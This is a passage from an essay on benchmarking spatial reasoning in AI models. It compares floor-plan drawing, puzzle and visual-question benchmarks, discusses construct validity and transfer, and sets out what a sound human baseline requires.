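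Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests something closer to a practical skill. A model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Half of the score depends on which rooms the plan connects. If an apartment has five doorways between rooms and the plan shows five, four of them correct, this part of the score is

4/(5 + 5 − 4) ≈ 0.67

because there are six different doorways in the two plans together. The rest depends on details such as the number of rooms and doors. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

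Sixteen of the 25 models in the original results for Humanity's Sixth Sense also have scores on Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests how well models draw floor plans. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.87, so the benchmarks appear to have excellent convergent validity, but they fail the test of discriminant validity. Humanity's Sixth Sense has separate scores for its physical and spatial questions and for its social ones, and the floor plan scores correlate at 0.80 with the spatial questions and 0.79 with the social ones. Judging by these models, drawing a floor plan is related about equally to understanding space and to understanding why people act as they do.

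The likely reason is that newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the abilities behind a set of test scores. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied it to a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The strongest factor appeared to reflect mostly the models' size.

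Kearns's solution is a statistical model in which a language model's size helps predict each of its abilities, and those abilities then predict its test scores, with some allowance for measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on tests that weren't used to fit it, and did so more accurately than an alternative based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. The tests were general language tasks, so the result doesn't show whether models have a separate spatial ability. A similar analysis of folding, rotation and assembly scores could, but leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so researchers would need a substitute, such as each model's score on tests of general knowledge.

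Some evidence suggests that spatial skill in models is not a single ability. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 overall on Humanity's Sixth Sense, by 53.6 to 44.6 percent. But on questions about what is within reach in a confined space, it scored 22 percent at its highest reasoning effort, while Claude scored 59. The overall scores don't show this gap, which is unlikely to be luck even if the category has only 27 questions, as the percentages suggest.

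### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

A model can score near the maximum on a puzzle test and far lower on another visual test. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Scale Labs lists the same model at 55.4 percent on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the highest of any model listed, while people scored 93.1 percent on that test.

Skill at finding rules in grids is therefore not enough for answering everyday questions about pictures. ARC scores could still predict which models answer those questions best, as long as the models keep roughly the same order on both tests. Someone can get 95 percent in arithmetic and 50 percent in calculus, and arithmetic marks may still be a good guide to who will do best at calculus. But ARC-AGI-1 can no longer predict the order of the leading models, because so many of them have exactly the same score. And since models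 usually receive ARC puzzles as text, there is little reason to expect the scores to predict how well models understand photographs.

Software tools for inspecting the pictures closed only part of the gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense. With them, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on a subset of 388 questions. Across four combinations of model and software, errors such as missing an important detail fell from 154 to 110 with tools. Zooming in on a flat picture adds no information about depth, and errors in which a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101.

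On the floor plans, by contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people, whereas GPT-5.5, one of the best models when the benchmark came out in May 2026, scores 0.362. This is evidence that the newest models can combine many views of a place into one layout. However, Andon Labs gives full credit to a plan that is correct after being rotated or reflected. A visitor following a mirror-image plan would turn left instead of right. A model could match people on this benchmark and still fail Shepard and Metzler's rotation task, which required telling an object from its mirror image.

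If puzzles and practical tasks depend on a common ability, training on one should improve the other. The evidence so far gives little support for this. The small networks trained on single PureSpace tasks mostly failed on the others. On SpinBench, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained specially for spatial reasoning scored 48.2 and 47.4 percent, while the ordinary version scored 54.0. Asking the weaker one to reason in writing raised its score only to 50.4. These are small models with low scores, and their spatial training didn't include folding or rotation puzzles, so larger models could respond differently.

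Researchers could test for transfer more directly by training a model on the Mind's Eye training set and then giving it floor plans to draw. They would also need to train a second copy for just as long on puzzles with no spatial content, because extra practice at answering questions can raise scores by itself. If only the first copy improved on the floor plans, it would have learned something general from the Mind's Eye puzzles.

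### What does a sound human baseline need?

Claims that a model has matched people, or is far behind them, depend on the human score as much as on the model's. Andon Labs tested people on 12 of the 50 apartments. If those 12 were easier or harder than the rest, the tie between people and Gemini 4 Carbon would disappear. The model also works through all 50 and keeps a notepad of lessons from earlier apartments, and people who see 12 can't learn as much. People and models should get the same items, or the paper should give the models' scores on the items that people answered.

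A baseline also needs enough people, even if each person answers many questions. In the SpinBench study, one participant answered 2,599 questions and the other 11 answered 200 each. Their average score on mental rotation was 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 32 points between individuals. With only 12 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 55 to 95 percent. The choice of participants matters too, since university students, for example, are likely to be better than average at puzzles. A paper should therefore describe a baseline as the score of "31 students" or "20 paid annotators" rather than "humans".

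People and models should get instructions and practice that are as similar as possible. People usually need a few examples to understand an unfamiliar puzzle, and a model can have the same examples in its prompt. In the SpinBench study, however, only the human participants saw whether each answer was correct, so they could work out what a confusing question meant and do better on the next one. The answer format has to match too. In Spatial-IQ, people's scores on the same kind of rotation roughly doubled when they could choose from pictures instead of giving a number.

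Time and pay affect how hard people try. Tests of spatial ability often have a strict time limit, so scores partly reflect speed. Models have no exact equivalent of a time limit, but designers can report how long people took and how much the model wrote. People paid a fixed amount per question earn more per hour by rushing, so a bonus for correct answers gives a better idea of what they can do. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, 20 annotators worked under the same open-answer conditions as the models and reported how sure they were. They were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions but still got 85.7 percent of those right, so careless or hopeless guessing is unlikely to have affected the score much.

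Filtering a benchmark's questions can raise the human score even though people are no better at the task. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions for Humanity's Sixth Sense, and reviewers kept the 522 on which they all agreed about the answer. This is a good way to remove ambiguous questions, but it also means that the human score of 93.1 percent comes from questions selected because people agree about them. In the SpinBench study, the participants themselves could flag confusing questions for removal. If people got 85 of 100 questions right and flagged ten, of which they had answered only two correctly, removing those ten would raise their score to 83 out of 90, or 92 percent. One group should therefore check the questions, and a different group should provide the baseline.
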